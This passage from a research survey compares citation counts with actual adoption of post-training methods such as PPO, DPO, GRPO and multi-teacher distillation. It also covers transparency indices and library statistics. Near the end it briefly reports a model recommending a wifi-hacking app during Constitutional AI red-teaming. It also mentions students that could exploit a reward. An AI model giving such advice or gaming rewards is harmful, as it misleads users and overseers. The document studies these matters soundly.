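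The names can also be misleading. Lite PPO uses PPO's loss without the network that normally estimates expected scores, and Hugging Face tells users to run it with the GRPO trainer. Hugging Face's library supports four of the five components of DAPO, another descendant of GRPO. A student who copies the suggested settings therefore runs only part of DAPO, but will probably still cite the DAPO paper.

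### Broad labels, inherited behaviour and discontinued methods

"RLHF" is an even less precise label. InstructGPT's RLHF used PPO. Alibaba also describes Qwen 2's preference training as RLHF, but a description of it that Chalkidis quotes includes DPO and not PPO. The team first ran DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs. It then had the model produce new answers, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on those.

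Qwen 2 counts as adopting RLHF in the broad sense and DPO in particular, but not PPO. If a report mentions only "RLHF", the algorithm is unknown. PPO would have been a fair guess in 2022, but it would have been wrong for Qwen 2 in 2024.

A model can benefit from a method that was not used to train it. DeepSeek, for example, trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs to transfer its reasoning, a process called distillation. GRPO helped produce the behaviour that these models imitate, but they needed only SFT to learn it. Listing them as GRPO models would therefore be misleading. This is best described as indirect use of GRPO, which falls short of adoption as defined above.

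Records of adoption also need dates. Meta used PPO for Llama 2 in 2023 and switched to DPO for Llama 3 in 2024. Both are adoptions, but Llama 2 is not evidence that Meta still uses PPO in 2026. Counting every model ever released favours old methods, as total citation counts do.

A company may omit a technique from a later report without having switched to another. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain in their documentation for GPT-5 and Claude 4 whether or how they used human-collected data in training. Both companies may have stopped using human comparisons or may only have stopped writing about them, so the correct entry in such a case is "unknown".

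### Counting adoption in ten language models

Cottier and colleagues tried to measure adoption directly. They argued that the number of large models using an innovation is a better guide to its influence than the number of innovations a company has produced.

One study listed the techniques described in a survey of large language models. For each technique, the study looked for the earliest paper that introduced it and noted which companies its authors worked for. Among language models with public documentation by June 2023, the study then took the ten trained with the most computing power and recorded from their papers which techniques each had used.

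Most of the 26 innovations on the final list concern the design of the network or its pretraining, such as the transformer or ways to represent a word's position in a sentence. RLHF is one of the few that concern alignment, and Cottier and colleagues credited it to the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They cited the InstructGPT paper as the origin of instruction tuning, which is SFT on examples of people's instructions and good replies.

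Google's innovations had 55 adoptions across the ten models, compared with 19 for OpenAI's and 13 for Meta's. These totals mostly reflect how many innovations each company had on the list (14 for Google, five for OpenAI and three for Meta). Each company's innovations averaged about four adoptions, so the method is better at showing which companies had many useful ideas than which had the most useful ones.

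Some results are fragile. Removing just one item (prompting a model with examples of a task) would put Meta ahead of OpenAI. Cottier and colleagues call their choices of innovations, origins and models "somewhat arbitrary" and urge particular caution with this part of their work.

Two of the study's selection rules matter a great deal for alignment research. The list includes only innovations that at least one of the ten models used, so it excludes famous methods that nobody adopted, which a comparison of citations and adoption should include. It also excludes innovations with purely academic origins, such as Adam, a widely used algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters. That made sense for a study of companies, but a general test would have to include them.

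#### The missing models

Cottier and colleagues left out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 because too little was public about which of the innovations these models used. All three were large enough for the sample, and the team estimated that GPT-4 had used more computing power than any other model.

This was a sensible decision because the list was mostly about network design, and OpenAI had disclosed little about that. But excluding GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 completely also removed two known users of RLHF. Chalkidis records that OpenAI disclosed training reward models for GPT-4 on human comparisons, and he treats the InstructGPT paper as the main documentation for GPT-3.5.

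The other choices also tended to lower RLHF's count. The cutoff came a month before the release of Llama 2 and Claude 2, chat models trained on human preferences. The sample included the first LLaMA, whose report describes no alignment from human feedback. Cottier and colleagues partly made up for this by crediting a model with fine-tuning methods used in later versions from the same company. PaLM, for instance, counts as a user of instruction tuning because Google later released Flan-PaLM. Even so, the sample consisted mostly of text predictors from just before chat assistants became dominant, so a low RLHF count in it would be weak evidence about the assistants people were using by the end of 2023.

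A count can still be useful when some models are undocumented, provided the uncertainty is reported. Suppose four of ten documented models used a technique and three other models are undocumented. The true figure for all 13 is between four (31%) and seven (54%). Reporting only 40% would hide that range by assuming that the missing three resemble the documented ten. Recording "yes", "no" or "unknown" separately for each technique would also have kept what was known about GPT-4 and RLHF.

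The ten papers have the same problem. Some were unclear about whether the developers had used a given innovation, and a developer could use a technique without mentioning it. Adoption counts based on documents are therefore usually minimum figures. They probably most understate the use of methods that developers think give them an advantage, since developers have the most reason to keep those quiet.

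### What developers disclose about training

The main documents to search are system cards and technical reports, in which developers explain how they built a model. Neither has a fixed format, so a developer can devote ten pages to a training method or leave it out.

Chalkidis graded the documentation for his six model families on ten questions, scoring each from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account). The questions included who chose the model's objectives, how many comparisons people made and how the developer used those comparisons in training. Only the GPT, Claude and Llama families had high-quality information, and only for their early versions. Most of the public information comes from papers published in 2022 and 2023. Later documents mainly cover benchmark results, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and new abilities such as handling images.

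The newer documents often give a goal without a method. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to follow its safety policies and to be less sycophantic, meaning less eager to agree with users, but SFT, DPO and several kinds of reinforcement learning could all serve those goals. Anthropic does name a method, Constitutional AI, in its documentation for Claude 3. This counts as own-lab adoption, though the documentation doesn't show how much of Claude 3's behaviour came from that method and how much from human comparisons.

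Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline. Companies may be keeping secrets, or their attention may have moved to reasoning and new abilities. They may have had nothing new to report about human feedback, or replaced much of it with data from models. If they had nothing new to report, the older papers are still a decent guide to current practice, but if they are protecting an advantage, those papers describe methods they have moved on from. It is impossible to tell from the documents alone which of these is true, and the answer may well differ from company to company.

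#### Transparency scores

A broader audit, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics from water use to whistleblower protection. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Only three of the 100 indicators are directly about training methods, so a company could fail all three and still score 97. The three are whether the company discloses all the stages of the model's development, whether it discloses what each stage was meant to optimize, and whether it has released code for training and running the model. Other indicators cover the abilities the company optimized for and the safeguards it added during post-training.

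The total score is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular company's algorithm is public. For example, DeepSeek published detailed papers on GRPO and on R1's training, yet Wan and colleagues place it with Meta and Alibaba in a group of influential open-weight developers that averaged only 30. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run or alter the model, but they can't tell from the parameters how the developer trained it. IBM and AI21 Labs also release weights and averaged 81, so open-weight developers differ widely in how much else they disclose.

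The fall from 58 to 41 probably overstates how much companies have cut back on disclosure. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages cover different questions and different companies. Some of the decline is certainly real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its computing power use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest.

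The scores also depend on how the information was gathered. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own transparency reports, and the index team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Some information may therefore be missing because a company was unwilling to fill in a long form rather than because it decided to keep its training secret.

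Late documentation also makes adoption harder to count. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was significantly late with its model card and report for Gemini 2.5. Anyone counting adoptions before Google released them would have had to list Gemini 2.5's methods as unknown, and could have wrongly concluded that Google, like Meta, had decided not to publish a report.

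### Which methods the TRL library supports

Public software offers a different kind of evidence of adoption. TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning) is Hugging Face's library for post-training language models. A researcher can supply a model and a dataset, choose a trainer such as DPO or GRPO, and start training with a few lines of code.

Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) announced the first full version of the TRL library in March 2026, more than six years after work on it began. By then the library implemented over 75 post-training methods. If implementation in a library counted as adoption, nearly every well-known method would qualify.

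TRL's history shows why a component's presence in a library shouldn't count as adoption. Its developers added a general component for "judges", which compare or score a model's outputs. People hardly used it because it did not match how they evaluated models. The code was still in the library in 2026, mostly as a leftover.

The short list of stable methods is more informative. Hugging Face promises not to break these without warning, while it may change or remove an experimental method in any release. At version 1.0, the stable trainers were:

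- SFT;
- DPO;
- reward modelling;
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt;
- GRPO.

Close variants of these methods were also stable. Hugging Face decides whether to promote a method by weighing how much people use it against how much work it takes to maintain. A heavily used method can be promoted even if its code is difficult to maintain, and a rarely used one can be promoted if maintaining it is easy. Ease of maintenance may have helped RLOO, because its code matches GRPO's almost line for line in many places, and maintaining both takes little more work than maintaining one. RLOO's place on the list is therefore weaker evidence of popularity than GRPO's.

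#### PPO's experimental status

The June 2026 version of Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation marked PPO as experimental rather than stable, and Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page still placed it in the experimental part of the library in July.

PPO does work, so failure is not the reason. Hugging Face tested its version on a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o mini, as the judge, gave the PPO model a preference rate of 64.7%, compared with 33.0% for the version trained only with SFT.

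PPO is also hard to run and maintain. The trainer has to manage the model being trained, a frozen copy of it, a reward model and another network that estimates expected scores. GRPO doesn't need the network that estimates scores, and it can replace the reward model with a simple program when the answers are checkable. PPO's experimental label could reflect low demand, difficult maintenance or both, and Hugging Face's rule does not separate the two.

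The label also applies only to TRL. In Hugging Face's comparison of TRL with other libraries, OpenRLHF and veRL both offer PPO, and veRL is designed for much larger training runs. Researchers who still want PPO may have switched to one of them. The evidence is consistent with a decline in PPO use among TRL's users, but it doesn't show that developers in general have given it up.

#### Promotions after version 1.0

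In March 2026 Hugging Face named Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) as a candidate for promotion. KTO learns from individual answers marked as good or bad, so it does not need pairs of answers. For the tenancy chatbot, a thumbs-down on one piece of bad legal advice would be enough, without anyone writing or choosing a better answer.

KTO was still experimental in the June documentation, but by August Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* page listed it in the main part of the library. The page also credits a developer with reworking the code, and Hugging Face had said in March that it wanted to reduce the differences between trainers before promoting any of them. Hugging Face may therefore have promoted KTO as much because its code was tidier as because it had new users.

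Version 1.11.0 also made a general distillation trainer stable. It trains one model to match the probabilities a stronger model gives to each possible next token. Hugging Face had said in March that it was considering distillation methods, but it named different ones. This suggests that the list can change quickly as the field changes, perhaps faster than citation counts. A comparison with citations therefore has to use a library version and citation data from about the same time.

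### Stars and downloads

Two public numbers are often used to judge a library's popularity. Stars are bookmarks that users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, can give to a project. Downloads from PyPI, the standard index of software packages for the programming language Python, come closer to showing installations. Hugging Face published both for TRL and six other libraries in March 2026:

| Library | GitHub stars | Monthly PyPI downloads |
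|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Factory | 69,000 | 25,600 |
| veRL | 20,200 | 101,600 |
| TRL | 17,800 | 3,000,000 |
| OpenRLHF | 9,200 | 3,600 |
| torchtune | 5,700 | 370,900 |
| Tinker | 3,000 | 363,300 |
| OAT | 600 | 218 |

LLaMA-Factory has nearly four times as many stars as TRL, but TRL has about 117 times as many downloads. Across the seven libraries, the rank correlation between stars and downloads is only about 0.18, where 1 would mean that both put the libraries in the same order and 0 would mean no overall relationship. Seven libraries are too few for a precise estimate, but the most popular library by stars is not the most popular by downloads.

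Part of the gap probably comes from how people install the software. Someone who copies LLaMA-Factory's code from GitHub adds nothing to its PyPI downloads. TRL gets downloads from people who never chose it, because other popular tools, including Unsloth and Axolotl, are built on it, and LLaMA-Factory relies on it for PPO and some preference methods. Automated systems that reinstall a package every time they test code can add many more downloads. Three million downloads a month could therefore come from far fewer people.

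Stars have the opposite weakness, because adding one takes a single click and people seldom remove it when they lose interest. A star may come from someone who trains models every day or from someone who liked the project's description and never returned, so, like a background citation, it doesn't by itself show use.

Neither number shows which methods within a library people use. Every installation of TRL includes SFT, DPO, GRPO and dozens of others that the user may never run. If downloads doubled because more people were running SFT, anyone using them to measure DPO would conclude that its use had doubled too. Counting the published models labeled with a particular trainer would better measure the use of individual methods, but only among people who publish their models.

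The numbers are least informative about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. These companies can write their own training code, which wouldn't appear in either column. If they use a public library, they can copy it to their own servers once and train a hundred models from that copy. The numbers also don't reflect the scale of a training run. Hugging Face reports that veRL has been tested on models with 671 billion parameters, yet veRL has about a thirtieth of TRL's downloads.

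Hugging Face, which maintains TRL, says the library is now part of production systems, so its use extends beyond students and university groups. But the company also says that most deployments are private and that it cannot see most of the software that depends on the library. Outsiders therefore have little chance of working out from TRL's download counts what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google run.

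## How far citations match use among training algorithms

Citations only partly match the training algorithms that developers describe in their technical reports. Developers have used the well-known algorithms PPO, DPO and GRPO in released models, but DPO's best-known variants are missing from the main published recipes. At least five developers had adopted multi-teacher on-policy distillation by August 2026, seven months after its first clear description.

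### DPO's loss for one pair of answers

DPO trains on the same data as a reward model: a prompt, the answer that people chose (y_c) and the answer that they rejected (y_r). For each pair it minimizes

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c)] − β · log[π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r)] )

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability assigned by a frozen copy made before DPO began, usually the SFT model. Each ratio measures how much more likely the answer has become. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the difference into a predicted chance that a person prefers the chosen answer, as it does in a reward model. The constant β controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy.

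In the tenancy example, the SFT model gave answer A (stop paying) 60% of the time and answer B (check your local rules first) 40% of the time. Suppose a labeler chose B. At the start, both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0, so the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Now suppose training raises B to 80% and cuts A to 20%. B's ratio is then 2 and A's is one third, and their logarithms are 0.69 and −1.10. With β at 0.1, the difference multiplied by β is 0.18, the predicted chance is 54% and the loss is 0.61, so the model can still reduce its loss substantially by moving further. With β at 1, the same shift would give a predicted chance of 86% and a loss of 0.15, so moving further could reduce the loss much less.

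The formula comes from RLHF's own objective, which is to earn the highest expected reward after the penalty for drifting from the SFT model. That problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the earlier scores of 1.5 for B and 0.5 for A, and set β to 1. The SFT model's 40% and 60% become 64% and 36%.

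The same equation can be rearranged to give rewards from probabilities: r(y) = β · log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when DPO takes the difference between their rewards. In the example, log(0.64/0.40) − log(0.36/0.60) is about 1, the difference between the original scores. The trained model's probabilities therefore define a reward model, which DPO fits to people's choices without building a separate one.

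The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms. If B fell from 40% to 20% and A from 60% to 5%, the gap would still be log 6 and the loss would still be 0.61, but the model would now give some third answer, which nobody had compared with anything, 75% of the time. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, reports that this problem, known as preference displacement, occurs in real training. How much it harms finished models is not well known.

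### GRPO's advantage for four answers

The network that PPO uses to estimate expected scores can need about as much memory and computation as the model itself, as *GVPO++* (2026) points out. GRPO replaces its estimate with the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt. *Translation with Thought* (2026), which applies GRPO to machine translation, gives the advantage of answer i as

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

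where r_i is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.

Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 four times, and a program gives 1 for the correct answer, 408, and 0 for anything else. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. GRPO then makes the tokens of the first and fourth answers more likely and those of the other two less likely. It uses the same clipping as PPO and adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

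If only the first answer were correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The correct answer's advantage would rise to 1.73 and each wrong answer's would be −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four answers were correct or all four were wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. Developers therefore have good reason to pick questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

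Some developers subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, as in the five training runs described in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 would then give advantages of ±0.5. The choice matters more when successes are rare. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.9 with the division and 0.9 without it.

Groups can also contain rewards unrelated to the answer. When a model practises tasks on a simulated computer, a crash may give a sound attempt a zero. The Korean company Upstage removes such attempts, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Upstage Solar Team, 2026). If more than half of the group remains, Upstage duplicates some of the remaining attempts to restore the group's size. Otherwise, it discards the group. The method still compares answers to the same prompt, so it counts as a modified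 GRPO under the rule used for GSPO.

### Published recipes from 2022 to 2026

Meta's recipe for Llama 2 was longer than InstructGPT's. Over several rounds, Meta repeated rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping those the reward model scores highest) followed by PPO. For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO, starting each round from the best models of the previous one.

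The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published a simpler sequence for Tülu 3: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. The Tülu 3 paper coined the acronym RLVR.

DeepSeek made reinforcement learning the main stage of training. It first ran GRPO on a model that had no prior SFT, then used the resulting model to supply examples of reasoning for R1. R1 went through SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT on its own filtered answers, and more reinforcement learning.

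In 2026, several developers used multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) to combine specialist models into one. Reports describing this include Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and, from the second half of the year, *Motif 3* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

The last column of the table shows whether an entry rests on the developer's own report or on the survey by Lambert and Timbers.

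| Model | Developer | Date | Methods named | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | OpenAI | March 2022 | SFT, reward model, PPO | Own report |
| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 | SFT, rejection sampling, PPO | Survey |
| Llama 3 | Meta | July 2024 | Rejection sampling, SFT, DPO | Survey |
| Tülu 3 | Ai2 | November 2024 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Survey |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | SFT, GRPO | Survey |
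| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | Late 2025 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Survey |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | January 2026 | SFT, reinforcement learning, MOPD with added rewards such as GRPO's | Own report |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | SFT, reinforcement learning | Survey |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | February 2026 | SFT, three stages of reinforcement learning, distillation between stages | Survey |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | April 2026 | SFT, GRPO, MOPD | Own report |
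| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | June 2026 | SFT, GRPO, RLHF for chat, MOPD | Own report |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | July 2026 | SFT, modified GRPO, MOPD | Own report |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | August 2026 | SFT, specialist training, MOPD | Own report |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | NVIDIA | October 2026 | Reinforcement learning, MOPD | Own report |

The survey does not list the reinforcement learning algorithm used for Tülu 3, Olmo 3, Kimi K2.5 or GLM-5. A term such as RLVR describes where the reward comes from, and developers can run RLVR with either PPO or GRPO, so both algorithms may have more users than the table shows.

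More developers have used DPO than its three entries show. Lambert also lists Hugging Face's Zephyr-β, NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B and Ai2's Tülu 2. Lambert's *Lecture 6* slides add more recent examples, all from the second half of 2025: Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Liquid AI's LFM2 and NVIDIA's first Nemotron 3 release. With Alibaba's Qwen 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, that makes at least seven developers. Such wide use is what we would expect for a paper as heavily cited as DPO's, so citations are a fair guide to whether developers have ever used DPO.

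Citation counts are a worse guide to what developers use now. None of the 2026 recipes in the table lists DPO as a stage. PPO appears only in the table's two oldest recipes, although NVIDIA still uses PPO's clipping during distillation.

### How multi-teacher on-policy distillation works

Xiaomi's procedure has three stages. The company first trains a general model with SFT. It then makes several copies and trains each by reinforcement learning on a single domain, such as maths, coding or safety. Finally, a single student model learns from all of these copies, which serve as its teachers.

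The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the system sends that answer to the teacher for the prompt's domain. The teacher writes nothing. It only calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token that the student chose. The advantage of the token at position t is

A_t = log π_teacher(y_t) − log π_student(y_t)

Suppose the student is answering the tenant and has written "a tenant who just stops paying". It gives the next word "can" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives it 0.8. If the student picks "can", the advantage is log 2, or 0.69, and training makes the word more likely. If it picks "cannot", which the student gives 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. The penalty falls on the word that would have made the legal advice dangerous, whereas GRPO would have given every token in the answer the same advantage.

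The student also learns from its own mistakes, because it trains on its own answers. This is called on-policy distillation. With SFT on the teachers' answers, it would train only on sentences that a teacher had begun well, and would get no practice in continuing one that it had begun badly.

#### One name for several procedures

Averaged over many samples, these advantages train the student to minimize the reverse KL divergence, which is large when the student assigns high probability to tokens that the teacher considers improbable. Xiaomi, NVIDIA and Motif estimate this divergence using only the token that the student sampled. DeepSeek found that this gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

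Upstage does the same. Its vocabulary has 196,608 tokens, so the teacher's probabilities for one small batch would fill about 26 gigabytes. The teacher therefore sends a compressed internal representation that is 48 times smaller, and the student's computers rebuild the probabilities from it piece by piece.

Some methods score several tokens rather than just one or all of them. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a November report on a model for engineering work, describes a version that uses the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest together. It also minimizes the forward KL divergence, which mainly penalizes the student for assigning low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) compares scoring one token with scoring several candidates in a 0.8-billion-parameter document-reading model, and scoring several worked better overall.

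Developers also disagree about whether to keep an ordinary reward. Xiaomi adds one for the finished answer by default. Upstage leaves it out because its teacher models have already learned from such rewards, and because a student model trained without a reward can't learn to exploit it. Upstage accepts that this makes the student less likely to surpass its teachers.

All these versions keep the defining step, in which specialist teachers score the student's own answers. They therefore count as one method with modifications.

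#### What it replaced

DeepSeek and NVIDIA still use GRPO alongside MOPD. DeepSeek trains its specialists with GRPO, and NVIDIA runs GRPO on all domains together before distillation. NVIDIA also trained the chat teacher for Nemotron 3 Ultra with several rounds of RLHF. In December 2025, DeepSeek trained six specialists for V3.2, then combined them by running SFT on their outputs and a final round of GRPO on mixed tasks. For V4, DeepSeek still trains specialists but replaces the mixed GRPO run with distillation.

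In a mixed run, training on one skill can make another worse, and each kind of task gets a smaller share of every batch as the developer adds more kinds. NVIDIA cites the smaller shares as its reason for training more than ten teacher models.

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared the method with its rivals on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Most of the team was at Xiaomi, where the method began. They trained specialists in maths, following instructions and software engineering, and scored each way of combining them on a scale where 0 is the starting model and 1 is the specialists' level:

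| Way of combining skills | Score |
|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.94 |
| Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 0.88 |
| Adding together the specialists' parameter changes | 0.86 |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 0.78 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 0.33 |

MOPD's lead over mixed training comes almost entirely from software engineering and instruction following. On the two maths tests, MOPD averaged 58.4% and mixed training 58.2%. MOPD reached the teacher's level on instruction following after about 25,000 examples, whereas mixed training needed at least 150,000 to come close. These counts appear to leave out the examples used to train the teachers, so the overall difference must be smaller.

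Results for MiMo-V2-Flash are also good but uneven. The student improved on ten of twelve benchmarks and matched or beat its best teacher on eight. Its score on the AIME 2025 maths competition rose from 89.3 to 94.1, just above the teacher's 93.9. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose only from 42.5 to 45.4, while the teacher scored 51.7. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. Ma and colleagues leave BrowseComp and creative writing out of their table for the model and describe its remaining shortfalls as modest.

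A lead of 0.06 on a scale that the method's own developers devised would hardly explain such rapid adoption. Convenience for large organisations probably matters as much. Separate teams can train their specialists at the same time, each with its own settings, and a failed coding run does not delay the maths team. Lambert and Timbers also attribute the adoption to growing knowledge of distillation and the rising cost of mixed reinforcement learning.

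#### Rapid spread and divided credit

By September, *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) was describing MOPD as a common way to combine several teachers, but Moonshot AI's and Z.ai's recipes do not include it. NVIDIA used it for Nemotron 3.5 Super but not for the smaller Lightning. Microsoft instead trained three specialists for MAI-Thinking-1, released in June, and combined them by SFT on their outputs, followed by more reinforcement learning.

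Citations to a single paper would have been a poor measure of MOPD's use. Xiaomi first described MOPD in a report on a whole model, so a citation to that report could be about something else, just as a citation to *DeepSeekMath* could be about something other than GRPO. The separate paper by Ma and colleagues appeared only in June, after DeepSeek had released V4.

Later developers spread the credit across more documents. When DeepSeek introduces the method, it cites an earlier paper on distillation from a single teacher and a 2025 blog post by Kevin Lu and the company Thinking Machines Lab. DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's reports both cite the post as "Lu" and "Lab", apparently because their reference software processed the company's name as a second author's. Upstage cites Xiaomi, DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Ma and colleagues together. The citation count for any one of these documents therefore reflects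 only part of the method's influence.

### DPO, its variants and SLiC-HF

DPO inspired many similar methods, including KTO, ORPO and SimPO, which are among the best known. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) calls the output of 2023 and 2024 an "algorithm zoo", and *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts dozens of papers by which part of DPO they change.

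KTO does without pairs of answers, while ORPO and SimPO do without the frozen copy of the model. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) combines SFT with preference training by adding this term to the SFT loss:

−λ · log σ( log[odds(y_c) / odds(y_r)] ), where odds(y) = π(y) / (1 − π(y))

and λ sets the weight of the added term. In the tenancy example, the SFT model's odds are 0.67 for answer B and 1.5 for answer A, which gives a loss of 1.18 before weighting. With B at 80% and A at 20%, the odds are 4 and 0.25, and the loss falls to 0.06.

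SimPO (simple preference optimization) uses each answer's average log-probability per token, so that a long answer is not at a disadvantage merely for having more tokens:

loss = −log σ( (β / |y_c|) · log π(y_c) − (β / |y_r|) · log π(y_r) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer should lead.

KTO, ORPO and SimPO don't appear in any of the recipes in the table, although other developers may have used them. Some released models were trained with similar methods. For its first Nemotron 3 release, NVIDIA combined DPO with binary classifier optimization, which, like KTO, uses good-or-bad labels. Liquid AI trained LFM2 with a version of DPO that adjusts for length, as SimPO does. A count of reports that name the three methods would miss that developers have adopted some of the ideas behind them.

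#### Convenience, timing and performance

Convenience helps explain why developers chose DPO over PPO. DPO needs only two models in memory, the one being trained and a frozen copy, while PPO needs four. Developers can also calculate the frozen copy's probabilities in advance, which cuts peak memory use by about half. But convenience can't explain why DPO stayed ahead of the easier variants available in 2024. ORPO and SimPO need no frozen copy, and KTO's labels are easier to collect than the preference pairs DPO uses.

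Timing is a better explanation. DPO appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF and most open chat models had been trained only with SFT. They still needed until autumn to find suitable data and the unusually low learning rates DPO needs. Zephyr-β then showed in October that the method could produce a good model. Anyone who tried a variant in 2024 had to give up settings that already worked, usually for a small change in the loss.

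SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) also trains directly on comparisons and came out before DPO, but it did not catch on. Lambert attributes this to a mixture of luck and effectiveness. Nobody can separate the two with one example, but SLiC-HF does show that DPO did not get its place in the recipes simply by being first.

In several studies that Lambert reviews, DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning, partly because it learns from a fixed set of answers and often from answers that other models wrote. He thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, and that most leading laboratories have the engineers to do something better. Lambert worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, which both use DPO, so he has no obvious reason to understate its value.

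Differences between the variants probably matter less than the choice of data. Geng and Lambert describe a student model that scored 76.0% on a set of school maths problems. SFT on answers from a model of similar ability lowered its score to 70.3%, and SFT on answers from a much weaker model lowered it to 46.4%. DPO, with the better model's answers as chosen and the weaker model's as rejected, raised the student's score from 76.0% to 81.5%. The student learned from the difference between the two sets of answers, even though imitating either set made it worse. Ai2 used the same idea for Olmo 3, pairing answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

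A variant that does well in a paper may do badly in a full training recipe. While working on Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert found that one SFT model could be worse than another before DPO and much better after it. A developer choosing between DPO and SimPO would have to test both with their own SFT model and data, because a published comparison could not settle which would work better there. Many would sensibly spend that time on better data instead.

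### Closed models

Nearly all the evidence since 2023 comes from developers of open-weight models, because developers of the leading closed models rarely name the algorithms they use. Lambert and Timbers say closed recipes in 2024 used many stages of RLHF, which could mean PPO, DPO or an unpublished algorithm. Lambert thinks leading laboratories can do better than DPO, but this is an informed guess rather than a disclosure by the companies.

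The share of developers using a method is very uncertain, even for one as visible as MOPD. Lambert and Timbers describe six recipes from 2026, each from a different developer, and three of them include MOPD. Whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use it is unknown, so the total could be anywhere from three to six of the nine developers. They chose the six recipes to illustrate how recipes had changed, so one half may be too high for developers in general.

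The pattern in the open reports may well extend broadly to closed models. The companies that build them all have to combine many skills in one model, and their researchers can read DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's reports. But these companies also have the most money to develop alternatives. DPO's citation count doesn't show whether any of them still uses it.

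## How far citations match use among methods for safe behaviour

Citations are a poor guide to which methods developers use to make models behave safely. Anthropic and OpenAI say they train models with methods they helped to develop, but the publications on those methods range from a paper with 2,673 citations to a blog post from May 2026. Constitutional AI is the only one of these methods that other companies have clearly reported using. Two older proposals, AI safety via debate and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, have hundreds of citations each, but no known report describes a released language model trained with either.

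### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI replaces people's judgements about harm with a model's judgements, guided by written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They gave it prompts that hired workers had written to provoke bad answers. When one prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The team asked it to identify anything harmful or illegal in that answer, and it replied that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. It then rewrote the answer to advise against hacking. The team repeated these steps with principles drawn at random, then used SFT to train a pretrained model on the final answers.

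In the next stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model judges which one fits a principle better. The judge's probabilities become the target for a reward model. If the judge gives answer B an 80% chance of being better, the loss is

−0.8 · log P − 0.2 · log(1 − P)

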